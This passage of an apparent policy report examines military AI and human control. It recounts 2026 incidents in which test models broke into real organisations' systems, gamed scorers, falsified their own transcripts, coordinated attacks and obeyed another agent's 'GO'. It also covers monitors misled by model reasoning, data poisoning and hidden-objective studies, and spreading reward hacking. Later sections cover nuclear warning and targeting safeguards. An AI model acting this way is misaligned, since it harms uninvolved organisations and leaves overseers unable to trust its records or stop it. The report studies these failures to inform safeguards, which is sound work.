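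The programme will also vary how much the red team knows about each system, which should show how much of the system's protection depends on secrecy. If the team succeeds only when it knows the model's details, keeping them secret is a real defence, but a thief or a disloyal employee of the supplier could undo it. The helicopter trials were reassuring partly because the red team failed despite its unusual access.

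SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for the assessments. No test results appear to be public. DOT&E is also still working out its methods. In fiscal 2025 it held three working groups on how to assess AI and what tools its red teams would need, while the services were already deploying new AI tools.

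## Compromised and misaligned AI models: the evidence

The best evidence on how AI models behave when controls fail comes from AI companies rather than armed forces. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long accounts of their cases. None of their models controlled a weapon, and both companies found that the models were trying to pass the tests they had been given.

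### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic regularly gives its models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a similar test, and Anthropic started checking its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

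The set-up was similar each time. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the exercises had noticed. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

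| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | No, although it had tried to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied and altered user records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
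| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | No, it kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into the system of a company unconnected with the exercise | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had arguably been reasonable in treating what they found as part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its main evidence was what Claude had written.

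The change of mind rests partly on replays, in which researchers restarted a model at a chosen moment and edited what it could see. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69 per cent of unedited replays. Adding a record that showed a genuine business several years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

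The Opus 4.6 case began when the model accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times and also looked elsewhere for the flag. The rules for autonomous weapons cover how people should be able to stop a system in some detail, but they cover much less about giving the system a working way to report that it can't do what they asked.

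Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. An officer who checks a targeting model by reading its explanation could be misled in the same way.

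Pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe, which resulted partly from a choice about usability. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The second did not practise on these tasks, and it also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. Armed forces will be tempted to make the same choice, since a model that stops to ask questions looks worse in a trial than one that always produces an answer.

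In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was fake, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real network.

In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Better isolation would have prevented the harm, and without it the model's own restraint was not enough.

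### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models had clearer instructions and went further. In July the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only one specified weakness in each target and warned that any other approach would fail. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible under that rule.

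AI agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. They gained some of their access using real users' credentials left exposed online.

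The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the flag, but thought the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. This was cheating on an enormous scale rather than a bid for power, although some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

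One exchange bears directly on military command. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems noted that it should not do so, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation because it looked like an order, although the second agent had no authority to give one. A permissive action link would not have responded to the message. Some other agents called the attack unethical and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

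The agents also interfered with the records of their own actions, leaving false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw only small trials of this, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but could not rule out subtler cases. It therefore seems unsafe to let a model that chooses targets write or edit the targeting records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require.

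OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The tests also left out the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT and can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A military customer that puts the same model inside its own software could lose that protection without changing the model.

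People missed warnings too. One OpenAI team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected service and wiped the board without understanding its purpose. Testing resumed, and the agents built a new one. Operators in the Pentagon's cyber tests had made a similar error when they ignored an alarm because it was always red.

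OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and judged its agents' behaviour misaligned. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, and quoted Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, as saying that the testing was "totally normal". Saxe thought the difference was that models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

The independent account also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Armed forces investigating a failure among thousands of agents would probably also have to choose between reading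 the material slowly themselves and having a suspect model analyse it quickly.

### Flaws planted in training

Nobody had set out to corrupt the models in those incidents, but a saboteur might try to do so through the training data. A 2025 experiment by Alexandra Souly and colleagues suggests that this takes less material than many researchers had assumed. They found that about 250 planted documents could give a simple backdoor to models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense in response to a trigger, and the models were small by current standards. A flaw that subtly changed a targeting decision might be much harder to plant.

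Finding such a flaw depends on what inspectors can examine. Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. A military buyer is in the fourth team's position if it can question a finished model but not examine how its supplier trained it.

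Even full access may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic searched its training records for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single one. It did show that training can create a dangerous habit. Its ordinary models never attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. Unlike those researchers, an inspector looking for sabotage would not know in advance what the model had been trained to do.

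### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents influenced one another, but an uncontrolled incident can't show how much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

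Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected. Once an accepted cheat appeared there, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Much of this effect came from the mark of approval. Before there was any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told in their instructions that code passing the tests would be accepted, compared with four of 68 who were not told this.

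Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway, presumably because the rejected code still showed them how. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet marked, but 82 per cent copied one already recorded as accepted.

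Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. It was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share to 12 per cent.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for a group. If each of twenty agents working separately has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the expected number of cheats is 1.4, and the chance of at least one is about 77 per cent (1 − 0.93²⁰). If an automatic check accepts the first cheat and shows it to the other 19 agents, about 18 of them would cheat too at the rate Vaid measured, whereas someone relying on tests of one agent at a time would have expected only one or two cheats in total.

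These rates come from programming problems and can't be applied to a battlefield. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, other researchers have found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. The finding also wouldn't apply to the twenty drones if each carried only a model that recognises vehicles, because such models don't read one another's work.

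Vaid's results are more relevant to language-model agents in a command system. Suppose that several agents propose targets and can read which earlier proposals officers approved. A tired officer approves one that skipped a required check for civilians. Later agents still have the written rule, but they can also see an approved proposal that broke it. The results suggest that these agents might then be much less likely to follow the rule.

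To reduce cheating, Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents cannot see. Replacing agents may also help. In the experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record and 39 per cent for fresh agents given only their predecessor's notes. Commanders could therefore retire agents after each mission, although the notes would still need checking.

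### What a safety review can promise

AI companies also try to estimate the overall danger from their models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. The report also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

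METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do worse, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

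This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Allowing such criticism to appear gives outsiders some reason to trust the process. The findings are still uncomfortable for a military buyer, because an assurance that depends on a model's limited ability no longer holds once the supplier delivers a more capable model, which buyers usually request. A nuclear lock, by contrast, still delays cleverer thieves, though for less time.

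### The Army's plan for cyber agents

The US Army wants AI agents built to break into computers. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents from Army Cyber Command about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. One document, which the command sent to possible contractors, calls for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to find and "neutralize" targets. The documents describe an early plan and don't show that the Army has such agents in service. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems this mandate would be "incredibly dangerous", because AI models had already attacked systems that nobody meant them to attack.

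Two of the protections that could have prevented the summer's break-ins would be of little use for Army agents that hack enemy networks. Filters against hacking would have stopped Claude, but they would also stop these agents from doing their job. The Army could not seal the agents off from outside networks either, since they have to reach the enemy's. It would have to rely more on precise orders, monitors that can block an action before it happens, and the agents' own willingness to stop.

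Precise orders are the easiest of these to implement, and the replays of Opus 4.7 suggest they can work. The model attacked the wrong company because its name resembled the target's and its site was within reach, and an explicit prohibition stopped it. But a military operator can't list every hospital or neutral company an agent might find in an enemy's network, so the order would have to name the permitted targets and rule out everything else. The agent would also need a way to tell a genuine change of orders from a message that merely says "GO".

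Directive 3000.09 would not require any of this. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities from its scope, so ECHOTRIBBLE would not need the senior review.

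## Command systems and the promise of human control

To reassure people about military AI, governments usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Their most precise promises concern nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that carries warnings to the President and orders to the crews, and AI is starting to be used in it. A person at the last step prevents a machine from launching missiles by itself, but provides much less protection if rogue software has already shaped the warnings and options they see.

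### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known commitment to human control in Lima in November 2024. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes China's account, which says the two leaders stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published similar wording. The commitment is not binding, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes it more broadly, as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven targeting system.

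General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made a wider promise to Congress in March 2025. Hays quotes him as saying that people would stay "in the loop" for everything "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach the President, as well as the order that follows. Britain, France and the United States had used similar wording in a 2022 UN working paper, without mentioning AI. An early draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI also included similar wording, but according to Shanahan the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

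Congress has not put "informing" into law. In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have made wording like Cotton's national policy. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed that December, is narrower. According to the text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions. None of these covers the warnings that reach the President. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear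 Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning.

The Center for AI Policy summarises Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", but the text it quotes does not contain that phrase. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the provision's official title as a "Sense of Congress". The wording sets no test for a system to pass and no penalty. The bill from the Office of Senator Slotkin would go further by prohibiting the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but its summary also focuses on the launch.

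The newest and vaguest commitment came from Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on television the next day in three ways: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single truck as its target, while the other two probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since someone who only watches is involved.

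Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters quoted. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China had already used the phrase "always under human control" in its account of the leaders' September talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Without a published text, nobody can tell whether the two governments agreed to the same thing.

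### From warning to order

Hays traces how the American command system would respond to an imagined Russian attack. The President and the commanders would have 15 to 30 minutes if the missiles were intercontinental, and might have only a few if they came from a submarine. The table lists each step with the uses of AI that Hays and Lin describe, most of which are proposals or experiments.

| Step | What happens | AI in use or proposed |
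|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Telling missiles from debris or reflected sunlight; merging data from many sensors |
| Assessment | Commanders confer by secure link and bring in the President if the threat looks real | Modelling how the adversary might react |
| Decision | The President chooses a prepared plan or one adapted to the crisis, and proves identity with a code | Suggesting and comparing options |
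| Order | The Pentagon's command centre sends a short encrypted message by several routes | Rerouting messages around jamming or a cyber attack |
| Execution | Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people act together | Checking authentication and spotting anomalies |

Some of this automation is old. By the 1970s American warning satellites relied on software that recognised the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust.

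Experts disagree about how much AI is in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) today. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment reports that simpler forms of AI already work in early-warning sensors. Cotton told Congress that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI, since some people would include software that recognises a missile's exhaust and others would not. Lin writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command.

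Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer sooner, giving more people more time to confer before the President had to choose. That would strengthen human control. But Hays also points out that the data comes from satellites held to different standards. The older warning satellites went through a strict certification process meant to ensure that they behave exactly as intended in a crisis. The Pentagon is now adding many more satellites, some of which may feed nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems without that certification. Officials have not settled how much weight to give the data from these satellites, so an AI tool that merged everything into one picture would have to use a weighting they had not agreed on.

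### A genuine order after a false warning

Lin imagines a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation, and the leader then decides. A human is still in the loop, as is usually promised, but the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the AI reports. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit called automation bias, and a nuclear crisis would leave little time to resist it.

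The safeguards further down the chain would not catch a false warning. The President's code shows that the President gave the order, and the crew's sealed codes show that the message is genuine, but neither shows whether any missiles are on their way. A President who acted on a false warning would pass every identity check, like the officer who uses a valid code to approve a strike on the wrong convoy.

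The American system has produced a convincing false warning of an attack without AI. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a live warning computer, which displayed a large Soviet strike. Lin argues that an AI merging all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Officers instead checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing. The alarm never reached the stage that Hays calls a missile attack conference.

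Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI that got its data only from the computer with the tape would have repeated the error, but one also connected directly to the radars might have noticed the mismatch before the officers did.

The 1979 alarm was an accident, so nobody had manipulated the other sources to confirm it, but a saboteur would have reason to try. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poisoned training data and tampered code can introduce backdoors into AI tools, and that manipulated inputs could distort early-warning analysis without anyone noticing.

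Bad advice could do as much harm as a false warning. If a corrupted planning tool lists three large strikes and omits a limited one, the President chooses from an incomplete list. A corrupted tool could also make a real attack look like an equipment fault, which would violate the "always" side of the always/never rule. In both cases a human would still make the final decision, as governments have promised, but software would have distorted the information behind it.

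Shanahan's main worry is AI outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about a rival's troop movements, and the summary might go into a broader assessment. The people preparing nuclear options might read that assessment without knowing that AI had written part of it. A rule about AI in NC3 would not apply to the analyst's use of the model.

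### The crew in the Soviet bunker

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Strategic Air Command feared that a Soviet strike would do the same to leaders in Washington. Soviet engineers built Perimeter to address their side's fear. It entered service in 1985 and would let the missile forces retaliate after losing the leadership.

David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the Soviet Perimeter system in detail, relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it. Leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. As these flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union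 considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

The evidence for the human role in Perimeter comes mostly from people's memories. Former Soviet officials whom a Pentagon contractor interviewed in the early 1990s disagreed about whether an automatic version had ever entered service. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Moscow has not published the rules its crew follows. The evidence is therefore too weak to confirm either the popular image of a machine that would have ended the world by itself or the claim that a person could always have stopped it.

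Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. This is an advantage over a system that puts leaders under pressure to launch within minutes. But the crew would have had to decide without word from their commanders and with little information beyond the system's own readings. They were humans in the loop and might have refused to launch, but they would have had almost no independent grounds for refusing. Perimeter would arguably have satisfied the Lima wording because it left the final step to people.

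### Which uses to bar, allow or test

Almost nobody wants AI to make the launch decision. Lin knows of no serious proposal for this and calls the image of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a caricature. People disagree about the uses between that extreme and harmless ones, such as a word processor that completes a typist's sentences.

Lin considers a use less risky if a mistake would do little harm, people have time to review the output, there is a clear way to judge whether it is right, and operators can isolate the tool if it fails. Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets these conditions well, as does working out flight paths for cruise missiles in peacetime, when planners have time to check them. Merging sensor data during an attack meets few of them. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some places, for example by helping to control access to weapons.

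The Federation of American Scientists relies more on testing. Its memo treats models of ageing warheads as less risky than tools for early warning or advice, although the warhead models could still leak secrets. It calls for a standard assessment of whether an AI tool invents information, whether its users trust it too much and whether attackers can manipulate it. It also proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that oversees the arsenal. None of the council's current members specialises in AI.

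Shanahan doubts that tests of this kind would be enough. He argues that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Small errors could spread from one AI tool to another and produce results that nobody predicted. He wants governments to trace how AI in nuclear and neighbouring systems could affect a decision, and to prohibit uses where the combined effect is too dangerous. He would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He welcomes AI in warhead design and weapon safety, but is unsure whether autonomous AI agents belong in nuclear command.

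The break-ins of summer 2026 support Shanahan on this point. OpenAI's agents found a way to contact one another and then joined in an attack. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this. His judgement that language models are too "brittle" for intelligence analysis on nuclear decisions is less certain, because it dates from 2025 and models have improved much since then. However, a more capable model is not necessarily easier to check for sabotage.

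Shanahan and Lin also disagree about diplomacy. Shanahan cites a 2020 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, which recommended that nuclear-armed states share information about their policies, work together on AI safety problems and discuss concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces. Shanahan thinks further talks could build on the Lima statement. Lin expects little from agreements to limit such AI, because nobody could verify them. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what a computer is running, and a state could disguise its code even from inspectors in the room. Lin would rather have each state limit its own uses.

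Lin is probably right that a rival could not check a ban on particular software, but SIPRI's first two suggestions do not require inspecting software. A public promise can also have effects at home. An officer who objects to an AI warning tool has a stronger case if the President has already promised that humans will control what informs the decision. That is a reason to prefer Cotton's wording to the Lima statement, even if no foreign government can verify either.

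### Targets faster than people can check

The same problem arises in ordinary war, where people already approve strikes with help from AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, describes militaries using AI to help decide whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

At a congressional human rights commission hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. A person who supervises several AI systems at once may not notice a wrong recommendation in time and often lacks the information to challenge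 it, but remains formally responsible for the strike.

At 5,000 targets a day, the highest rate that Steckler cites, a new target arrives about every 17 seconds. Assuming an officer needs ten minutes to check a target properly, checking a day's targets would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. At the older rate of about 100 targets a day, two officers working eight-hour shifts could check nearly all of them. A military that adopts the faster system without adding people to check its output reduces human control, even if someone still approves every strike.

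Armed forces have good ways to authenticate an order, because a code shows who sent it, but no code can confirm the facts behind the order, such as whether a building on a target list is still a barracks. When an American strike hit an Iranian girls' school, the records still listed the school as a military facility. A second officer who consulted the same records would have confirmed the mistake.

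Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A mobile missile launcher may leave before a slow review ends and then fire on their troops. Oliverio notes that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and that its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. AI can also help people check, for example by comparing a proposed target with more sources than a tired analyst could read. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out software that only recommends targets, so it does not settle how much checking each recommendation needs.

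### What independent confirmation would take

The two-person rule, the natural model for checking a warning or a target, does not provide two independent checks when both people read the same corrupted screen, however honest and well trained they are.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose only one in 1,000 on-screen warnings of incoming missiles is real. A second officer at the same screen will see missiles whether or not they exist, so the officer's agreement leaves the chance of a real attack at one in 1,000. Suppose a separate radar reports missiles in 99 per cent of real attacks but in only one in 1,000 false alarms. If the radar also reports missiles, the odds of a real attack rise by a factor of 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), and the chance becomes about 50 per cent. A third source of the same quality that also reported missiles would raise it to about 99.9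 per cent.

Shared software can remove most of this benefit. If one false alarm in ten came from a fault that also made the radar falsely report an attack, a matching radar report would raise the odds of a real attack only about tenfold. The chance of a real attack would then be about 1 per cent instead of 50.

A second source therefore needs its own sensor, its own software and its own route to the person who decides. The United States already has separate sensors, because its satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways. An AI tool that merges their data could remove much of this advantage if leaders saw only the merged picture. Leaders would keep more of the advantage if they also saw each sensor's report separately, and if a simpler program processed at least one of those reports.

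The people must be independent as well. Anyone who checks a warning needs the training to recognise an error and the authority to stop the process, and should have no reason to assume, as people did at Minot, that a colleague has already checked. Shanahan's disclosure rule would help, because people need to know that a summary was written by AI to treat it with suitable caution.

More sources also make disagreement more likely, including during a real attack. If retaliation required every source to agree, an enemy could prevent it by silencing one of them, but acting on a single source would let one corrupted model start a war. Requiring two out of three is a reasonable compromise, provided the three do not share a fault.

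Lin points out that a country could reduce the danger of a false warning by giving up weapons that it must launch quickly or lose, such as missiles in silos, because its leaders could then wait for much better evidence of an attack. He does not say whether a country should do this. The United States deliberately does not reveal whether it would launch on warning or wait until after the first explosions.

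In conventional war, commanders can often choose how long to take before approving a strike. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a building that has been on a target list for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so there is time to check a recent photograph first.

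## Proposals for weapons that limit their own use

Human approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on, so some researchers propose building limits into the weapon itself, as a permissive action link does for a nuclear weapon. No published proposal is an exact equivalent for weapons that rely on AI. The closest ones limit where a weapon works, which attacks its software may carry out, or what its computer chips may run. None appears to be in service in the form proposed.

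### Active shields

An active shield is a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for the idea in 1987, writing that until then "defense has required weapons that are also useful for offense". An army can use the same tanks to defend a border or to invade a neighbor, for example. But nobody could start a war with a weapon that could sense its circumstances and fire only in response to aggression.

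*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea of weapons that limit their own use to a future in which the United States develops very powerful AI well before its rivals. A rival that feared for its survival might attack while it still could. The United States could reduce that fear by showing that its new weapons were useless for a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A promise would do little to reassure the rival, since a government that planned to attack would make the same promise. A physical limit would also constrain later governments with other intentions.

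The shield therefore serves a different purpose from a PAL, which restrains individuals but not the state that holds the codes. Patell and Guest set three conditions for the shield to work.

Rivals must be confident that the weapon has the constraint, that its owner can't remove it, and that the owner isn't building replacements without it. Arms inspectors have solved easier versions of this problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Software gives off no comparable signal for inspectors to measure. A machine-checked proof could show that a program respects a limit, but a foreign inspector would still need to know that the missile runs that program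 and that the owner has no other missiles without the limit.

Constrained weapons must also make up enough of the arsenal, but a percentage can be misleading. If 900 of 1,000 missiles were active shields, a rival would still ask whether the other 100 were enough for a first strike. The United States already has a large nuclear arsenal with no such constraint, so adding a few shields would not reassure rivals.

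Finally, the weapon must be designed so that neither side can deceive it about whether an attack has happened. The owner might want to fool it into unlocking, and an enemy might want to keep it locked during a real attack. The always/never rule is meant to prevent the same two failures, but here a sensor reading replaces the President's order. In 1979, a training tape caused a false warning of a Soviet attack, which shows how hard it is to detect an attack reliably even when nobody is trying to cheat. Negotiating the test for an attack would also be difficult, because each government would have a reason to argue for whichever test it privately knew how to fool.

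An imperfect shield could still be useful, because a rival has less reason to panic if a defensive strike would probably work and a first strike would probably fail. But nobody has built a shield that meets this standard, and Patell and Guest call the idea speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a limit today, and "far from obvious" that it should.

The shield is meant to reassure rivals, but if it worked, it would also stop an intruder or a misaligned model from using the weapon to start a war. It would do less against a saboteur, who could tamper with the constraint before delivery. The attack would unlock the weapon, so nobody would hold a key in the usual sense. But whoever could update the weapon's software would have much of the power of a PAL code holder.

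The same paper considers a harsher mechanism, which would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if credible evidence showed that the United States had struck first. The precedent is a diplomatic one, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one participant complained, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Sanctions imposed in error can be lifted, but a false alarm that shut down a country's military data centres could leave it defenceless when it most needed protection, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause one.

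### A limit on place and a limit on purpose

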